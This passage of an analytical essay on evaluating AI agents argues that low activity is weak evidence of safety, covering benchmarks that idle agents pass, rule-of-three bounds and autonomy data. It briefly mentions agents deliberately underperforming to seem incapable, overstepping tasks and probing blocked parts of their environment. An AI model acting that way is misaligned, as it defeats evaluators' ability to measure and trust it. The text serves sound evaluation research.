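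The comparison alone can't separate ability from default, because both come with the model. It also changes several things at once. In the mixed world, Horizon and Spark had neighbours who could vote for their pitches, give them credits and bring proposals to their attention, but who could also rob them or burn down buildings they needed. Two GPT-5-mini agents would put less load on OpenAI's servers than ten, so rate limits might matter less. Horizon and Spark also filled only two of the ten roles, so we can't tell from them how the model would have behaved in the other eight.

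### One run, and what the press made of it

The figures for each world come from one run. Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration several times and say overall behaviour was consistent but the numbers varied. They chose cheaper models to keep costs down. They don't treat the results as a ranking or claim that the models caused the differences. Emergence AI also disclaims causal conclusions in its post.

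Ten deaths in one town are also weaker evidence than ten deaths in separate towns, because a single failure of coordination can kill all ten agents. If they don't vote for one another's pitches, credits run out for everyone. Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. For example, the company's post reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, while Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations.

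Press reports claimed more than this evidence supports. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, writes that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". They may have given survival too little priority, but they probably didn't forget it, since the harness put their energy level and the warning about death in the prompt at the start of every turn. Huxiu's Chinese article *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026) describes a society that was too rational and lacked a survival instinct. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* says that the agents discussed cooperation at length but never did much. That would fit a passive default, but Akkil and colleagues don't report how much the agents talked.

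Calling the agents paralysed or risk-averse would also go too far. They may have taken thousands of actions, and an agent that doesn't know how to recharge can die without being cautious. Their low crime count doesn't show caution, because they did little else either.

A small rerun could test some of this without the original logs. An evaluator could place each GPT-5-mini agent alone in its own copy of the town with plenty of credits, and tell half of the agents in their prompts that recharging works only at home and which tool to use. If only the agents given this information survived, the others had probably lacked it. If both groups survived, the original agents were probably able to recharge, and the next thing to test would be their difficulty in earning credits from one another.

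## What low activity does and does not show about safety

The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, which someone choosing a model might count in their favour. Spelled out, the argument from inactivity to safety goes like this:

- The agent did no harm in the test.
- It had the opportunity to do harm.
- It was able to do harm.
- In deployment, it will have the same limits and instructions.
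- Therefore, it will do no harm in deployment.

Deployment rarely matches the test exactly, and what happens when something changes depends on why the agent was inactive. If the two did match exactly, the reason would hardly matter, because an agent that can't work out how to delete a database won't delete one, and neither will an agent without permission to do so.

### Where the argument fails

If an imposed limit caused the inactivity, the agent may not have had a chance to do harm. For example, an agent has little time to do anything in a run that ends after two turns.

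A capability ceiling undermines the claim that the agent could have done harm. If an agent never manages to open a file of passwords, we don't learn what it would have done with them. Deliberate underperformance is worse for the evaluator, because the agent only seems unable to do harm.

Low activity supports a claim of safety best when it comes from a behavioural default, since the agent was able and free to act and still did no harm. But that conclusion depends on the instructions staying the same. An agent whose default is to do almost nothing also hasn't shown that it can tell harmful actions from useful ones. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 overstepped less than DeepSeek-v4 mainly because it acted less.

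An agent that does little can still hurt people by neglecting work, and a count of harmful actions does not include that harm. Kozachek and Srivastava consider omitted work one of the main near-term risks of using agents in public services. When an agent writes nothing, a member of staff has to notice that nobody has done the job.

### How long each explanation lasts

| Cause of the inactivity | Claim it undermines | What can end the inactivity |
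|---|---|---|
| Imposed limit | The agent had the opportunity | A change of settings |
| Behavioural default | The instructions will have the same effect in deployment | A new prompt or harness |
| Capability ceiling | The agent was able | A new model or better elicitation |

A limit can disappear in seconds without the evaluator knowing. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But a limit works whatever the model tends to do, so an operator who keeps one in place and checks that it works has better protection than an operator who relies on the model's default behaviour.

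A default can change whenever someone edits the prompt. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, a short note about the user changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions.

A capability ceiling is harder for a user to raise, but the operator doesn't always choose when the model changes. Kozachek and Srivastava had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. In open-ended runs, Sonnet 4 left a file that contradicted the records 13.3% of the time, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, although the prompt also changed.

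A new harness can also bring out more ability in the same model. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Switching between competitive harnesses changed the pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 percentage points, about a third of the spread between models. A safety result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness, prompt and limits, and an operator who changes any of these may need to repeat the test.

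### What a record of no harm supports

Suppose each run has the same probability $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest value of $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 60 harmless runs, the upper bound is about 5%. If the true rate were that high, an assistant that ran every half hour would cause harm more than twice a day on average. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless runs.

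Medical researchers use the same rule, known as the rule of three, when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends it for samples of more than 30. The guide also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of agents. A test that checks only the final state of a folder could miss a file that the agent copied elsewhere, and a ten-minute run can't reveal harm that takes a day to develop.

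The bound is weaker for each part of a test than for the whole. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If an evaluator divides 60 runs equally among four kinds of task, each kind has 15 runs and an upper bound of 18%.

Suppose an agent acts in only 12 of its 60 runs and does no harm. For that prompt, it is correct to say that the harm rate is below 5% per run. But if a new prompt gets the agent to act in every run, what matters is the harm rate among runs in which it acts, and 12 harmless runs can only show that this rate is below about 22%. Even that assumes that the agent's new actions are as safe as those it chose to take before.

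These bounds apply only to the conditions that the evaluator tested. Kozachek and Srivastava counted how often agents probed the boundaries of their environment, mostly by reasoning about Python modules that the harness had blocked. Under the same open prompts, agents averaged 0.87 such turns per run in the nearly empty folder and 0.34 in the offices. An agent that behaves well in a full office may therefore behave differently when it has little to work with. In addition, no messages arrived and no deadlines passed in the offices during a run, so an agent that mainly reacts to events would look inactive there and might be much busier in a real office.

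### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing

An inactive agent can also get credit for restraint it never exercised. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes requests that the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts them as successes if the database ends up unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that sends only empty replies passes these tasks without reading the ticket rules. In the paper's tests, such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%.

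Some newer models did even worse. On 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, but 30% for GPT-5, 20% for o3 and 16% for GPT-4.1. If these are the same tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 19 and GPT-5 passed 15, so GPT-5 failed at least four tasks that the idle agent passes, probably by making changes it shouldn't have made. Doing nothing was better in those cases, but the score doesn't show whether a passive agent understood why.

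Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a corrected version in March 2026. Its *𝜏³-Bench* describes fixes to incorrect expected actions, ambiguous tasks and loose grading, many of which came from outside audits. When Zhang and colleagues audited the corrected version, an agent that did nothing still earned full marks on 23 airline tasks, because the correct solution leaves the database unchanged and the grader checks only the database. On another 33 airline and banking tasks, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one attempt with a small error, such as a missing step. It caught only 53% of such errors on average.

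Researchers at Princeton offer a version of the original airline test that omits 24 of its 50 tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists faults in those tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Omitting the tasks makes the scores more accurate, but an idle agent can still pass any remaining task whose correct answer is to change nothing.

Many benchmarks can't be passed by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues also checked 72 command-line and scientific tasks, and an agent that did nothing failed all of them. Doing nothing passes a test when the correct final state is the same as the starting state. Safety tests often have this form, because they check that something bad didn't happen. If a test counts only harmful actions, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

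Evaluators can guard against this by running a do-nothing agent through the test and reporting its score next to the others. They can also pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, such as changing a refundable ticket. An agent then has to apply the rules to do well on both kinds of request, because an idle agent fails every permitted one and an agent that agrees to everything fails every forbidden one.

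### How much autonomy deployed agents use

Anthropic's study suggests that agents in ordinary use do less on their own than they could. It measured how long Claude Code works after a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one stretch in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

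The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that greater ability can't be the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

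That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A small job may need only a 45-second stretch. Users may be setting harder tasks, which would lengthen the stretches, while faster models shorten them. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which would suggest that the model matters too. A better test would give the same tasks to the same model with and without human interruptions.

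The data also come from Anthropic, which is studying its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can handle more autonomy. Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software, so other work may look different. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking its labels against the underlying data. Anthropic acknowledges these limits.

Claude's reasons for stopping help separate the explanations. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so many of these stops are probably behavioural defaults. In another 12%, Claude needed a password or other access it didn't have, which is an imposed limit.

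A supervised agent's good safety record partly reflects the supervision, so it doesn't show how the agent would behave without it. Users who stop approving each action may still keep watching. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of its working stretches, compared with 5% for newer users.

### When doing little is the right choice

It can be reasonable to want a passive agent. Kozachek and Srivastava describe how their university chose a model to advise applicants on admissions. Data protection rules and a preference for open models limited the choice to European candidates such as Apertus-8B, which had produced something in 90% of its open-ended office runs, and Mistral-Small, which had done so in 3.3%.

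The university treated invalid actions, boundary probing and files that contradicted the records as failures, and filler as a drawback. It chose Mistral, which took no invalid actions, hardly ever probed its boundaries, and left no filler or contradicting files. Much of what Apertus wrote was filler.

This makes sense for an assistant that mainly answers questions, because it needs little initiative and a wrong deadline could cause an applicant to lose a place. When Mistral had no task, its output tended to be a request for an instruction, which is helpful if someone is there to give one.

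However, an agent that did nothing would also have passed the university's criteria. Mistral's 3.3% is 6 runs out of 180. If it wrote files in only about that many runs, the absence of contradictions is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% per run with a file. About 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs with checkable files contained a contradiction, and a model with that error rate would still produce no contradictions in six such runs about 16% of the time.

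The open-ended runs are therefore good evidence that Mistral won't fill the university's folders with unwanted documents, but weak evidence that its advice will be accurate. To test accuracy, the university could ask it several hundred typical admissions questions and count the wrong answers and the questions it fails to answer.
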